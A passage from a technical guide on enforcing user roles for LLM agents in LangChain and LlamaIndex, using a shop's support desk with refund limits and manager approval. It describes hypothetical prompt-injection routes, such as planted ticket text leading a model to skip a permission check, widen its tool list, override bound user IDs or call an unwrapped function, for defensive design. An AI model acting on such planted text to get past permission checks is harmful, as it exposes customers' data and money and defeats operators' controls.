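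A role can also change while an agent is working. Suppose an administrator removes a worker's `manager` role at 10:05, and her token, which lists her roles, is valid until 11:00. If the permission check reads her role from the token, her agent can export the customer list for another 55 minutes. Her agent also keeps the old role if the application copies her roles into the runtime context when a run starts, since LangChain doesn't change that context during the run.

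The remedy is to pass the user ID in the runtime context and look up her current roles before each tool call. Roles that she selected for the session count only if she still holds them. If a back end relies on tokens, a role change may not take effect there until the existing tokens expire. With 60-second tokens and a fresh role lookup at each exchange, that delay is at most a minute. Revoking the original login doesn't necessarily cancel tokens already exchanged from it, because Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. Looking up roles again is especially important when a run pauses for human approval and resumes the next day.

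Revoking a worker's role doesn't remove data the model has already read. If the conversation contains a customer's address, the agent can repeat it to the worker without another tool call, so the application should end the session when she loses a role that gave her access to data.

### How a policy engine answers a request

Until now the role lookup has been a few lines of Python. A policy engine moves that decision into a separate service or library, which is useful when the shop's website, administration page and agents should all follow the same rules. The engine only returns yes or no, so code around the tool still has to call it and enforce the result.

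OpenFGA stores permissions as short facts called tuples, each linking a user or group to an object. For the support desk, two of them might be:

```text
user: user:worker-17          relation: assignee  object: role:support
user: role:support#assignee   relation: can_call  object: tool:read_customer
```

`role:support#assignee` stands for everyone assigned to the support role. When worker 17's agent requests `read_customer`, the application sends OpenFGA a `Check` with `user:worker-17`, `can_call` and `tool:read_customer`. OpenFGA finds that support staff can call the tool and that worker 17 is one of them, so it returns `allowed: true`. If the administrator deletes the first tuple, later checks return `allowed: false` unless another tuple grants the same access.

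The application can use the same facts to filter the tool list. A `ListObjects` query returns every tool that worker 17 can call, and the application offers only those to the model. `ListObjects` and `Check` read the same tuples, so the list and the call-time check can't disagree because someone updated only one of them.

In OpenFGA's example, people and groups can hold roles, but one role can't inherit from another. To make every manager a member of `support`, the shop would have to extend the authorization model or assign managers to both roles. For a time-limited grant, the application also sends the current time with the request. It has to get that time from the server's clock, because a time written by the language model could make an expired grant appear valid.

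Cerbos, another policy engine, works similarly with LangChain. According to Cerbos, the application sends the user's details, the tool's name and the target before each tool call, and the engine checks them against written policies. Cerbos advertises decisions in under a millisecond, but a separate service also adds network time and can fail. If the engine doesn't respond, the application must refuse the call, so an outage stops all the agent's tools.

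Permit.io packages its permission check as a LangChain tool, which makes the check easy to misuse. In the company's tutorial, ordinary Python code calls the check before booking an appointment, which works. But if a developer added the check to the agent's tool list, the model would decide whether to run it, and planted text could lead the model to skip the check.

With three roles and one application, the shop can keep its Python function. It could switch to an engine later without changing the tools, as long as every permission check goes through that function.

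### Official guidance in late 2026

No official body had published a finished guide to agent identity by November 2026. The US standards agency NIST came closest with a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, apply to agents inside a company. NIST also plans a practice guide with working examples. The draft consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to handle authority that a user delegates.

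NIST received over 600 formal responses. The programme entry for Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration project as planned.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, is further along with technical drafts. Its October 2025 whitepaper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues), discusses delegation between agents and authority that lasts while a user is away. In June 2026, the foundation announced two working group drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One, known as COAZ, lets an MCP tool specify which authorization check a call requires, so that different gateways and policy engines can apply it. This would partly fill the gap MCP leaves between tools and permissions.

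The other draft, AARP, covers actions that a policy can't allow yet. In the Foundation's example, an agent attempts a payment above a set threshold and is told that the payment needs approval. A manager approves it through the company's usual process, and the policy engine then decides again before the money moves. A support worker's request for a 150-euro refund could follow the same route instead of failing. Both drafts can still change.

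The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, made token exchange a proposed standard in 2020. But McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications are inconsistent across token types in how they represent an agent acting for a user. This was an individual's draft, not an agreed IETF position, and its April version was set to expire on 1 November. A team building now can rely on short-lived tokens, audience checks and token exchange, but should keep the code that reads `act` claims in one place, because the format of those claims across systems may still change.

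## Enforcing the roles in LangChain

In LangChain, the support desk can enforce its permission matrix with two short pieces of middleware and a few checks inside the tools. The application first passes the worker's verified ID into each run. One piece of middleware removes forbidden tools from the list the model receives, and the other refuses forbidden calls. The code follows LangChain's documentation from late 2026, when 1.5 was the current series. A team should test it with the exact version it has pinned before relying on it.

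### Passing the worker's identity into a run

The runtime context needs three facts about the worker:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class DeskContext:
    user_id: str                    # from the verified login token
    selected_roles: frozenset[str]  # from the role menu in the interface
    ticket_id: str | None = None    # the ticket open on the worker's screen
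```

The application passes an instance of this class at each run, as LangChain's *Runtime* shows:

```python
agent.invoke(
    {"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": text}]},
    config={"configurable": {"thread_id": thread_id}},
    context=DeskContext(claims["sub"], selected_roles, ticket_id),
)
```

`claims` holds the contents of the login token after the application has verified it. The role menu runs in the worker's browser, where she could alter it, so the next function keeps only the selected roles that she still holds. `staff.roles_of` stands for a query to the shop's staff database.

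```python
def with_juniors(roles):
    found = set()
    for role in roles:
        while role:
            found.add(role)
            role = INHERITS.get(role)
    return found

def current_roles(runtime):
    ctx = runtime.context if runtime else None
    if ctx is None:
        return set()
    held = with_juniors(staff.roles_of(ctx.user_id))
    return held & ctx.selected_roles
```

`with_juniors` lets a manager work as a viewer. If the context is missing, the function returns an empty set, which permits nothing. If the database query fails, the exception stops the run before any tool starts.

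The `thread_id` needs its own check because it selects a saved conversation. LangChain advises developers to keep it stable while passing a new context at each run. If the application accepts any thread ID that a browser sends, a trainee could continue a manager's conversation and ask for a customer's address from an earlier message. Tool checks would not stop this. The application should record who started each thread and refuse everyone else.

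### Hiding tools and refusing calls

This function builds both pieces of middleware for one agent, using the `allowed` function from the shop's policy:

```python
from langchain.agents.middleware import wrap_model_call, wrap_tool_call
from langchain.messages import ToolMessage

def role_middleware(agent_name):
    @wrap_tool_call
    def refuse_forbidden(request, handler):
        name = request.tool_call["name"]
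        if allowed(current_roles(request.runtime), agent_name, name):
            return handler(request)
        return ToolMessage(
            content=f"Refused: this user may not run {name}.",
            tool_call_id=request.tool_call["id"],
            status="error",
        )

    @wrap_model_call
    def show_permitted(request, handler):
        roles = current_roles(request.runtime)
        tools = [t for t in request.tools
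                 if not isinstance(t, dict)
                 and allowed(roles, agent_name, t.name)]
        return handler(request.override(tools=tools))

    return refuse_forbidden, show_permitted

check, tool_filter = role_middleware("general")
agent = create_agent(
    model, tools=DESK_TOOLS, context_schema=DeskContext,
    checkpointer=checkpointer, middleware=[check, tool_filter],
)
```

`handler` is the function that runs the tool. LangChain's *Custom middleware* explains that middleware may call it once, several times or not at all. When `refuse_forbidden` returns without calling it, the tool does not run.

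The refusal is a `ToolMessage`, the same type of object as an ordinary tool result. LangChain requires one for every tool call, matched by ID. The model receives the refusal and can explain it to the worker. If the check raised an exception instead, it would stop the whole run by default, according to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*.

For the trainee's 40-euro refund, `current_roles` returns only `viewer`, so the model receives `search_help` and `read_ticket`. If the model tries to call `issue_refund` anyway, `refuse_forbidden` returns the refusal.

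`show_permitted` drops tools that arrive as dictionaries, which are the model provider's built-in tools. These run on the provider's servers, where `refuse_forbidden` can't intercept them, so a developer who wants to offer one must decide in `show_permitted` who gets it.

A web application that runs the agent asynchronously with `ainvoke` also needs asynchronous versions of both hooks. LangChain recommends writing the middleware as a class when a hook needs both synchronous and asynchronous versions. The developer should test a refusal under both `invoke` and `ainvoke`, because a check that works under `invoke` may still fail under `ainvoke`.

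### Checking the arguments inside the tool

`refuse_forbidden` decides only by the tool's name. The refund function reads the worker's identity through `ToolRuntime` and checks the amount:

```python
from langchain.tools import tool, ToolRuntime

@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float,
                 runtime: ToolRuntime[DeskContext]) -> str:
    """Pay money back to a customer for an order. Amount in euros."""
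    limit = refund_limit(current_roles(runtime))
    user_id = runtime.context.user_id
    if not ledger.reserve(runtime.tool_call_id, user_id,
                          order_id, amount, limit):
        return "Refused: this refund is over a limit or already made."
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return f"Refunded {amount} euros on order {order_id}."
```

`ledger.reserve` stands for the database transaction that applies the shop's refund limits. It also records the tool call's ID, because middleware that retries failed tools can run the function twice for one call. Without that record, a retry would refund the customer again if the first payment went through but the provider's response got lost.

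`read_customer` applies the open-ticket rule, so it no longer needs an argument from the model:

```python
@tool
def read_customer(runtime: ToolRuntime[DeskContext]) -> str:
    """Return the name, address and orders of the open ticket's customer."""
    customer_id = tickets.author_of(runtime.context.ticket_id)
    return customers.read(customer_id, on_behalf_of=runtime.context.user_id)
```

### Whether a hidden tool still runs

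If the shop used only the filter, LangChain would still run a hidden tool when the model requested it. In LangChain's source code, `_make_model_to_tools_edge()` sends the model's tool calls to the tools node without checking them against the filtered list. It skips only calls that already have a result and calls that only format a structured answer. The tools node then looks up each tool by name among those the developer registered when creating the agent, which include `issue_refund`.

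That copy of the code dates from February 2026, when 1.2 was the current series. LangChain's release notes up to 1.5.0 list no change to this behaviour, but they cover only highlights. A team on 1.5 should therefore confirm the behaviour by having a scripted model call a hidden tool.

The behaviour is also deliberate. In a support article about agents with more than 30 tools, LangChain tells developers to register every tool so that the executor can run any of them, and then to filter which tools the model receives. The filtering is meant to shorten the prompt and help the model choose a tool.

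The article's example would be a poor permission check for another reason. The model starts with a few core tools and calls `search_tools` with a keyword to find more. The filter then adds every tool whose name or description contains that keyword. An empty keyword matches every tool, because in Python every string contains the empty string. Text in a ticket could therefore lead the model to expand its own tool list. In the support desk, `show_permitted` would have to run after such a filter and cut the list back to the tools the worker's role allows.

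### Three filters from the documentation

LangChain's page on tools has three example filters, which read the conversation's state, the long-term store and the runtime context. None has a matching check in `wrap_tool_call`, so they hide tools from the model but don't block calls to them. Each filter also shows tools it should hide in at least one situation.

**The state filter** shows only tools whose names start with `public_` until a field called `authenticated` is true. But a tool can change the state by returning a `Command` object, and whoever starts the run can set state fields too. LangChain's middleware guide itself passes a `user_id` this way, next to the user's message. If a web endpoint forwards the browser's data to `agent.invoke` unchanged, a visitor could add `"authenticated": true` to it. The repair is to take the answer from the verified identity:

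```python
is_authenticated = bool(current_roles(request.runtime))
```

The same example hides an advanced search tool until the conversation has five messages. That rule can reasonably depend on state, because bypassing it does no harm. One of LangChain's unit tests, reproduced in *wrap_model_call()*, also hides an admin tool according to an `is_admin` flag in the state. That is fine for testing the filter, but an application that copied this code would have the same weakness.

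**The store filter** looks up a list of enabled tools for each user. It filters only if it finds a record, so a user without one gets every tool, including `export_tool`. The example keeps its records in memory. After a restart no user has a record, and everybody can export until someone restores them. The repaired version treats a missing record as an empty list:

```python
record = request.runtime.store.get(("features",), user_id)
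enabled = record.value.get("enabled_tools", []) if record else []
tools = [t for t in request.tools if t.name in enabled]
request = request.override(tools=tools)
```

Tools can also write to the store, so no tool should be able to write under the `features` key. The shop avoids this problem by keeping roles in its staff database.

**The role filter** comes closest to the support desk's needs. It falls back to `viewer` when a run has no context, gives viewers the tools whose names start with `read_`, and gives admins everything. For editors it uses a denylist that contains only `delete_data`, so they could use a new `purge_archive` tool at once. An allowlist repairs this for all three roles:

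```python
PERMITTED = {
    "viewer": {"read_data"},
    "editor": {"read_data", "write_data"},
    "admin": {"read_data", "write_data", "delete_data"},
}
ctx = request.runtime.context if request.runtime else None
permitted = PERMITTED.get(ctx.user_role, set()) if ctx else set()
tools = [t for t in request.tools if t.name in permitted]
request = request.override(tools=tools)
```

This version also gives no tools to a run without a context. The viewer fallback would suit a public help page, but at the support desk it would let an unidentified caller read customers' tickets.

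### Identity on Agent Server

Agent Server is LangChain's server for running agents behind a web interface. On Agent Server, `runtime.server_info.user.identity` holds the authenticated user if the team has set up authentication and uses langgraph 1.1.5 or later. Everywhere else, including local development and most tests, `server_info` is `None`.

LangChain's example of a login check, `auth_gate`, stops a run only if `server_info` exists and contains no user. If a team moves the same agent to its own web server, `server_info` becomes `None` and the check lets every request through. A check that depends on this identity has to deny in both cases:

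```python
def verified_user(runtime):
    server = runtime.server_info
    if server is None or server.user is None:
        raise PermissionError("No authenticated user")
    return server.user.identity
```

A shop that runs its agent on Agent Server should call `verified_user(runtime)` wherever the earlier code reads `ctx.user_id`, because a client that starts a run through the server's interface can usually supply the context too, and could put a false user ID in it. For the same reason, the code shouldn't fall back to the context when `server_info` is missing. Developers who want to run the agent locally can give their tests a fake `server_info` without changing the check.

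LangChain's products have two other kinds of permission that are easy to confuse with permission to run a tool. Agent Server can apply access rules to its own resources, such as saved conversations. LangSmith, the company's platform for tracing and deploying agents, has workspace roles for the colleagues who build and operate them.

| Permission | What it decides | Example |
| - | - | - |
| Agent Server resource rule | Who may open a thread or start an agent | A trainee can't continue a manager's conversation |
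| LangSmith workspace role | Who may see traces or change settings in the workspace | A developer can inspect yesterday's runs |
| Support desk role | Which tools the agent may run for a user | A trainee's agent can't issue refunds |

A resource rule that lets a trainee start the agent does not limit what the agent then does. A workspace role does not restrict tools either, but it may expose their results. Traces can record each tool call's arguments and output, so a developer with permission to view them could read customers' addresses without having any role at the support desk. The shop should either keep such data out of the traces or restrict access to them as tightly as access to `read_customer`.

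### MCP tools and tools added during a run

LangChain's `MCPAdapter` fetches an MCP server's tools and converts them into LangChain tools. The module is still in beta. The shop's allowlist blocks any of these tools whose name isn't in the matrix.

However, the MCP server's owner chooses the tool names. If a courier company named one of its tools `read_ticket`, every role's existing permission for `read_ticket` would cover it. The shop should select MCP tools by name, as with the Gmail bundle, and refuse to start the agent if two tools share a name.

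Each converted tool carries metadata about its origin, which can include a `destructive_hint`. LangChain suggests using this hint to require approval for destructive tools. The server provides the hint about its own tool, so a missing hint doesn't justify skipping a check.

`MCPAdapter` accepts a fixed token, an OAuth login or separate authentication for each user. A fixed token is a service credential, so the courier's system can't distinguish between the workers.

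An agent can also gain tools while it runs. In an October 2025 test posted on LangChain's forum, *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, a developer supplied tools only in the model-call hook. The model called one, but the run ended without executing it. LangChain's current documentation shows how to make such tools work, using a `wrap_model_call` hook to add the tool to the list and a `wrap_tool_call` hook to supply the function when the model calls it. Neither hook in the example checks the user, so whether roles are enforced for the added tool depends on where the shop's own middleware sits in the order.

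### The order of middleware

The first middleware in the list wraps all the others, which has different consequences for the two checks.

`refuse_forbidden` belongs near the front of the middleware list. LangChain mentions caching as one use for these hooks, and a cache can return a stored result without calling the handler. If the shop cached the results of `read_customer` and listed the cache before the check, a trainee could receive a record stored for a manager without the check ever running. With the check listed first, it would refuse the trainee before the cache ran. The check also covers tools that later middleware supplies during the run.

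`show_permitted` belongs at the end of the middleware list, because any middleware after it could add unfiltered tools.

This order leaves one gap, because middleware nested inside the check can use `request.override(tool=...)` to replace the function behind a call. If it swapped a refund function into a `search_help` call, the check would have approved the call as `search_help`. Reviewers should find and read every such override. The limits inside `issue_refund` still apply however it is called.

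In the Deep Agents package, a developer's middleware runs after the built-in stack, so listing the check first doesn't make it the outermost. Deep Agents also adds its own file tools. Since version 0.7.0 (July 2026), these include `delete`, which can remove a whole directory. The shop's allowlist blocks all of these tools until someone adds them to the matrix.

### Subagents

A developer can wrap a second agent in a tool, so that the first agent passes it part of the work. The first agent's middleware checks the call to that tool, but the second agent runs its own loop, and the calls inside it go through its own middleware. Deep Agents accordingly accepts a separate `middleware` setting for each subagent. The refund agent therefore needs its own checks, and the wrapper has to pass the worker's context along:

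```python
refund_check, refund_filter = role_middleware("refunds")
refund_agent = create_agent(
    model, tools=[issue_refund], context_schema=DeskContext,
    middleware=[refund_check, refund_filter],
)

@tool
def ask_refund_agent(task: str, runtime: ToolRuntime[DeskContext]) -> str:
    """Ask the refund agent to handle a refund."""
    result = refund_agent.invoke(
        {"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": task}]},
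        context=runtime.context,
    )
    return result["messages"][-1].text
```

If the developer forgets to pass the context, `current_roles` returns an empty set and the refund agent can't do anything. Workers will report that quickly. Forgetting the middleware is worse, because everything appears to work without the name check.

Both `ask_refund_agent` and the `refunds` agent need entries in the policy. The first agent writes the `task` text, which a hostile ticket may have influenced, and the `refunds` agent receives it as a user's request. To stop a handover from adding permissions, the wrapper can add the calling agent's name to the context, and the check can allow the tool to run only if every agent named there has permission to run it.

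### Pausing a call for human approval

`HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` can pause a run until a person decides on a tool call. The developer lists the tools that need approval in `interrupt_on`. Other tools run without a pause, including any new tool that no one has added to the list. The middleware needs a checkpointer, which saves the run's progress, because the decision may come hours later.

A `when` condition can restrict the pause to certain calls, such as refunds above 50 euros. By default, the middleware evaluates this condition before LangChain validates the arguments, so the condition should also pause the run if the amount is missing or isn't a valid number.

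The person can approve the call, edit it, reject it or answer in the tool's place. Setting a tool to `True` allows all four, according to LangChain. For `issue_refund`, the shop might allow only approval and rejection. A manager who wants a different amount would then have to reject the call and have the worker ask again.

By default, the middleware bundles several paused calls into one request, and LangChain requires the decisions in the same order as the calls. If the approval page sorted the calls by amount, a manager could approve the wrong one. Version 1.4.6 added `interrupt_mode="per_call"`, which gives each call its own request and ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

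Nothing in the answer identifies who gave it. An example from LangChain's documentation, which rudaks (2025) reposted on a Korean blog, resumes a run with a list of decisions and a thread ID but no approver. A worker who can resume her own thread can therefore approve her own refund. The application has to check the approver before it resumes the run:

```python
from langgraph.types import Command

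def resume(pending, approver_id, answer):
    own_request = approver_id == pending.context.user_id
    if own_request or "manager" not in staff.roles_of(approver_id):
        raise PermissionError("You may not approve this call")
    return agent.invoke(
        Command(resume=answer),
        config={"configurable": {"thread_id": pending.thread_id}},
        context=pending.context,   # the worker who asked
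    )
```

`pending` is the application's own record of the paused run, and `approver_id` comes from the approver's verified login. The resumed run keeps the context of the worker who made the request. If the application passed the manager's context instead, `refuse_forbidden` would look up the manager's roles and let through a refund the trainee is forbidden to make. This mistake is easy to make on Agent Server, because a run the manager resumes there would carry her login. The shop's own backend should check the approver and then resume the run as the worker.

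Approval also doesn't raise a limit, so a support worker's refund of 150 euros still fails inside `issue_refund` after a manager approves it. If the shop wants approval to allow larger refunds, `issue_refund` has to look up a recorded approval for that order and amount.

What a person can change in an edit depends on the mode. According to LangChain's JavaScript reference, *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a person can change both the tool's name and its arguments. In per-call mode, an edit can't switch tools. LangChain checks the new arguments against the tool's schema, but the schema doesn't limit the amount.

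The shop's own rules apply to an edited call only if they run after the pause. In the default mode they do, because the pause comes right after the model's response and before the tool-call hooks. LangChain's release notes don't specify where the pause happens in per-call mode, so the approval middleware should stand before the check in the list:

```python
middleware=[approval, check, *other_middleware, tool_filter]
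```

When the approval middleware is listed first, any pause inside a tool-call hook comes before the role check, which looks up the worker's roles again after the manager answers. This order also helps in the default mode. Hooks that follow the model's response run from last to first, so the approval middleware runs after any others that alter the call, and the manager sees the call as it will reach the tool.

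Version 1.5 also offers `AutoModeMiddleware`, a beta feature that uses a decision model to block tool calls it classifies as risky. It might catch an unusual refund that the worker's role permits. But it only predicts risk, so it can't replace checking what the worker is allowed to do.

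## Enforcing the roles in LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex's agent classes have no equivalent of LangChain's middleware, so the support desk's permission check works best inside the tools. For each request, the application builds a new set of tools without those the worker's role forbids. It wraps each remaining tool in a function that rechecks the role at every call. The code follows LlamaIndex's online reference, which seems to document a release slightly older than 0.14.24.

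### What runs around a tool call

The source code in LlamaIndex's reference gives a developer several places to add code, but only some of them can stop a call.

| Place | When it runs | Can it refuse the call? |
| - | - | - |
| `get_tools` | Before each model call and again before each tool call | Yes, by leaving the tool out |
| `ToolCall` event | Just before the tool runs | No |
| `_call_tool` | Around the function | Yes, if a developer overrides it |
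| The function itself | During the call | Yes, if it begins with a check |
| `callback` | After the function | No |
| `ToolCallResult` event | After the callback | No |

LlamaIndex writes the two events to a stream that the application can read, for example to show progress. The workflow doesn't wait for a reader, so a program that detects a forbidden `ToolCall` event can log the call but can't reliably stop it.

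The callback can't refuse a call, because the source code in LlamaIndex's *Function* runs it after the function and passes it the function's result. This is easy to miss in LlamaIndex's *Function call with callback*, an example of human approval in which a callback prompts the user to decide whether to send a greeting to Karen. The example is safe because `send_hello` only returns the greeting and the callback sends it. If a developer attached the same callback to the shop's `send_email`, it would request approval after the email had gone out.

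A callback can still change what the model receives, for instance by removing a customer's address from a result. To withhold a result, it has to return a replacement, because LlamaIndex keeps the original if the callback returns `None`. Even when the callback returns a replacement string, the original stays in the output's `raw_output` field and reaches the event stream, so the application should filter those events before forwarding them to a browser.

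### Building the tools for each request

The shop can reuse its policy functions and the `DeskContext` class from the LangChain version. Here `user` is a `DeskContext` that the application creates from the verified login:

```python
import inspect
from functools import wraps
from llama_index.core.agent.workflow import FunctionAgent
from llama_index.core.tools import FunctionTool

def roles_now(user):
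    return with_juniors(staff.roles_of(user.user_id)) & user.selected_roles

def guarded(fn, user, agent_name):
    if not inspect.iscoroutinefunction(fn):
        raise TypeError(f"{fn.__name__} must be an async function")

    @wraps(fn)
    async def run(*args, **kwargs):
        if not allowed(roles_now(user), agent_name, fn.__name__):
            raise PermissionError(f"This user may not run {fn.__name__}.")
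        return await fn(*args, **kwargs)

    return FunctionTool.from_defaults(async_fn=run)
```

`wraps` copies the original function's name, description and signature, so the model receives the same schema as it would without the check. The test for an async function is needed because `await fn(...)` on an ordinary function would run the refund and then fail, and the model would receive an error for a refund that had gone through.

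The next function defines the tools and selects the permitted ones:

```python
def desk_tools(user, agent_name):
    async def read_customer() -> str:
        """Return the name, address and orders of the open ticket's customer."""
        customer_id = tickets.author_of(user.ticket_id)
        return customers.read(customer_id, on_behalf_of=user.user_id)

    async def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
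        """Pay money back to a customer for an order. Amount in euros."""
        key = f"{user.ticket_id}:{order_id}:{amount:.2f}"
        limit = refund_limit(roles_now(user))
        if not ledger.reserve(key, user.user_id, order_id, amount, limit):
            return "Refused: this refund is over a limit or already made."
        payments.refund(order_id, amount)
        return f"Refunded {amount} euros on order {order_id}."

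    functions = [read_customer, issue_refund]   # and the other tools
    roles = roles_now(user)
    return [guarded(fn, user, agent_name) for fn in functions
            if allowed(roles, agent_name, fn.__name__)]

agent = FunctionAgent(tools=desk_tools(user, "general"), llm=llm)
response = await agent.run(user_msg=text)
```

Both tools read `user` from the surrounding function through a closure, so the model can't change the worker's identity through a tool argument.

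LlamaIndex doesn't pass the tool call's ID to the function, so the refund needs another key to prevent a double payment. This version builds the key from the ticket, order and amount. A second, legitimate refund of the same amount on the same order and ticket would have to go through the administration page.

The application must create a new agent for each request, because an agent shared between workers would keep the tools and identity of whoever it was built for. Requests can share the `llm` object, which holds no user data.

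### If the model names a hidden tool

Suppose a trainee's agent has only `search_help` and `read_ticket`, but the trainee asks for a refund and the model requests `issue_refund`. LlamaIndex looks only among the agent's own tools, so `issue_refund` doesn't run. LangChain would run a registered tool even if a filter had hidden it.

| Method | If the model names a tool it wasn't shown | Main weakness |
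| - | - | - |
| Separate tool list for each user | LlamaIndex doesn't find the tool | Can't limit arguments or notice a role change during the run |
| Checking function around each tool | The check refuses the call | A developer may forget to wrap a new tool |
| Arguments bound with `partial_params` | No protection | The model can replace the bound values |
| Tool retriever | The tool runs if a search for its name finds it | Chooses by relevance |
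| Overridden `_call_tool` | The check refuses the call | Doesn't cover every way of running a tool |

The support desk combines the first two methods. The list keeps forbidden tools away from the model, and the checking function detects when a worker loses a role during the run.

`partial_params` is riskier than it looks. A developer can use it to set `user_id` to `worker-17`, and LlamaIndex then leaves `user_id` out of the schema. At the call, however, it merges the two sets of arguments so that the model's values win:

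```python
all_kwargs = {**self._field_defaults, **self.partial_params, **kwargs}
```

If planted text leads the model to write a `user_id` anyway, that value replaces `worker-17`. Some model providers can force a model to follow the schema exactly, but `AgentWorkflow` doesn't check the model's arguments against it. Python's `functools.partial` has the same weakness. With a closure, an extra `user_id` causes an error because the function has no such parameter.

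A tool retriever gives little protection, because the second search, for the name "issue_refund", would probably find the tool. A shop with hundreds of tools can still use a retriever if it builds the searchable collection from the user's permitted tools. It should also refuse duplicate names, because LlamaIndex runs the retrieved tool when a listed one has the same name.

Overriding `_call_tool` puts the check in one place, but `FunctionAgent` and `AgentWorkflow` each have their own version of that method. If a developer adds the check to a subclass of `FunctionAgent` and places the agent in an `AgentWorkflow`, the workflow uses its own method and the check never runs. The underscore marks the method as internal, so it may change without notice. Code that runs tools outside a workflow, for example through `LLM.predict_and_call`, may also bypass the override.

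With `CodeActAgent`, the model writes Python code that calls the tools, and this code can bypass all of these methods unless it runs in isolation. An override receives only the call to the tool that executes the code, not the calls that code makes. The wrapped functions check the role, but `wraps` stores the original function in `__wrapped__`, so the model's code could skip the check by calling `issue_refund.__wrapped__` directly. The shop should run such code in a sandbox that holds neither the payment key nor the database password.

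### Identity in the workflow's Context

A tool can receive the workflow's `Context`, an object that holds data for the run, by declaring a parameter of that type. LlamaIndex keeps this parameter out of the schema and overwrites anything the model supplies for it. But every tool that receives the object can change its contents, so a permission check shouldn't read the user's identity from it. For example, the `set_name` tool in LlamaIndex's *FunctionAgent / AgentWorkflow Basic Introduction* writes a name chosen by the model into the context's state, much like LangChain's `set_user_name`.

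Anything under the key `state` also goes into the prompt. By default, LlamaIndex places it before the user's message, so an access token stored there would reach the model provider.

LlamaIndex applies `initial_state` only if the `Context` has no state yet, so reusing a `Context` carries the old values into the next run. If one worker continued another's conversation, the state would still contain the first worker's ID.

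Until recently, values could also leak between separate conversations because runs of one `AgentWorkflow` object shared the same initial state. A change that a tool made for one worker could appear in the next worker's run. LlamaIndex's change log lists a fix in version 0.14.23, from June 2026.

With `desk_tools`, the identity stays outside the `Context`, so none of these problems affects the permission check. Saved `Context` objects still need the same ownership check as LangChain's thread IDs because they contain the conversation. One of the two serializers in LlamaIndex's introduction, `JsonPickleSerializer`, uses Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads a tampered file. Saved contexts should therefore stay on the server.

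### Handoffs between agents

When one agent hands a conversation to another, the new agent's tools replace the old agent's, but the new agent keeps the conversation history, including the results of earlier tool calls. If the ticket-answering agent reads ticket 4830 and then hands over to a refund agent, the refund agent also receives the paragraph planted in that ticket.

The handoff also persists after the request ends, because LlamaIndex stores the current agent's name in the `Context`. The worker's next message in that conversation goes straight to the refund agent.

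`can_handoff_to` limits which agents the handoff tool's description offers to the model. A team should test whether the tool also refuses other names. Even if it does, any tool with access to the `Context` can write an agent's name under `next_agent`, and LlamaIndex will switch to that agent. It is safer to leave forbidden agents out of the workflow:

```python
answering = FunctionAgent(
    name="ticket_answering", description="Answers customers' tickets.",
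    tools=desk_tools(user, "ticket_answering"), llm=llm,
)
agents = [answering]
if allowed(roles_now(user), "refunds", "issue_refund"):
    agents.append(FunctionAgent(
        name="refunds", description="Issues refunds.",
        tools=desk_tools(user, "refunds"), llm=llm,
    ))
workflow = AgentWorkflow(agents=agents, root_agent="ticket_answering")
```

For a trainee, this workflow contains only one agent, so LlamaIndex adds no handoff tool. A support worker's workflow does allow a handoff, which makes `issue_refund` available in the conversation. A shop that never wants handoffs to add permissions should leave the refund agent out of this workflow.

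### Waiting for a manager's approval

In LlamaIndex's documented approval pattern, the tool itself pauses by calling `ctx.wait_for_event`, which sends an `InputRequiredEvent` to the application. The application shows the question to a person and returns a `HumanResponseEvent` with the answer. A developer can use `requirements` to list values that the answer must contain.

LlamaIndex's example uses `requirements` to accept only an answer whose `user_name` is "Laurie". The application copies that name from the question into the answer, so anyone at the keyboard answers as Laurie. An application can therefore use `requirements` to match an answer to a question, but not to verify who gave the answer.

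A tool that receives the `Context` could also send a `HumanResponseEvent` itself. The support desk therefore keeps approvals in its own database and uses the event only to wake the tool:

```python
from llama_index.core.workflow import (
    Context, HumanResponseEvent, InputRequiredEvent,
)

# inside desk_tools
async def issue_refund(ctx: Context, order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Pay money back to a customer for an order. Amount in euros."""
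    key = f"{user.ticket_id}:{order_id}:{amount:.2f}"
    if not amount <= 50:
        await ctx.wait_for_event(
            HumanResponseEvent,
            waiter_id=key,
            waiter_event=InputRequiredEvent(
                prefix=f"Refund {amount} euros on order {order_id}?",
                request_id=key,
            ),
            requirements={"request_id": key},
        )
        if not approvals.granted(key):
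            return "Refused: no manager approved this refund."
    ...  # limit, reservation and payment as before
```

When a manager answers, the application checks her login before it records anything:

```python
def answer_refund(handler, pending, approver_id, approved):
    own_request = approver_id == pending.user_id
    if own_request or "manager" not in staff.roles_of(approver_id):
        raise PermissionError("You may not approve this refund")
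    approvals.record(pending.request_id, approver_id, approved)
    handler.ctx.send_event(HumanResponseEvent(
        request_id=pending.request_id, response="answered"))
```

`pending` is the application's own record of the request, and `handler` is the object that `run` returned.

The code before the wait runs again after the answer arrives. According to comments in LlamaIndex's source, the wait works by raising an exception. The exception ends the function, so LlamaIndex has to call it again from its first line. LlamaIndex's introduction confirms that unfinished functions in saved runs start from the beginning.

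Any code that sends, pays or deletes must therefore come after the wait. If `issue_refund` paid first and then waited, it would attempt the payment twice. The repetition helps the permission check, because `guarded` looks up the worker's roles again when the run resumes.

The key must stay the same on both passes because a random ID would change when the function restarts, and the tool would ask a new question instead of finding the answer. A tool also shouldn't catch every exception around the wait, because it would also catch the exception that pauses the run and might continue without approval.

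LlamaIndex's examples use the question's text as the `waiter_id`, and LlamaIndex sends only one question per ID. `FunctionAgent` allows parallel tool calls by default, so the model could request two refunds at once. If both used "Are you sure you want to proceed?" as the ID, the manager would see one question, and her answer might release both payments. The shop uses a different `waiter_id` for each combination of order and amount, so the manager sees a separate question for each.

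As in LangChain, if the application saves the run and restores it the next day, it has to rebuild the agent with the identity of the worker who made the request, not the manager's.

### Documents behind a permitted tool

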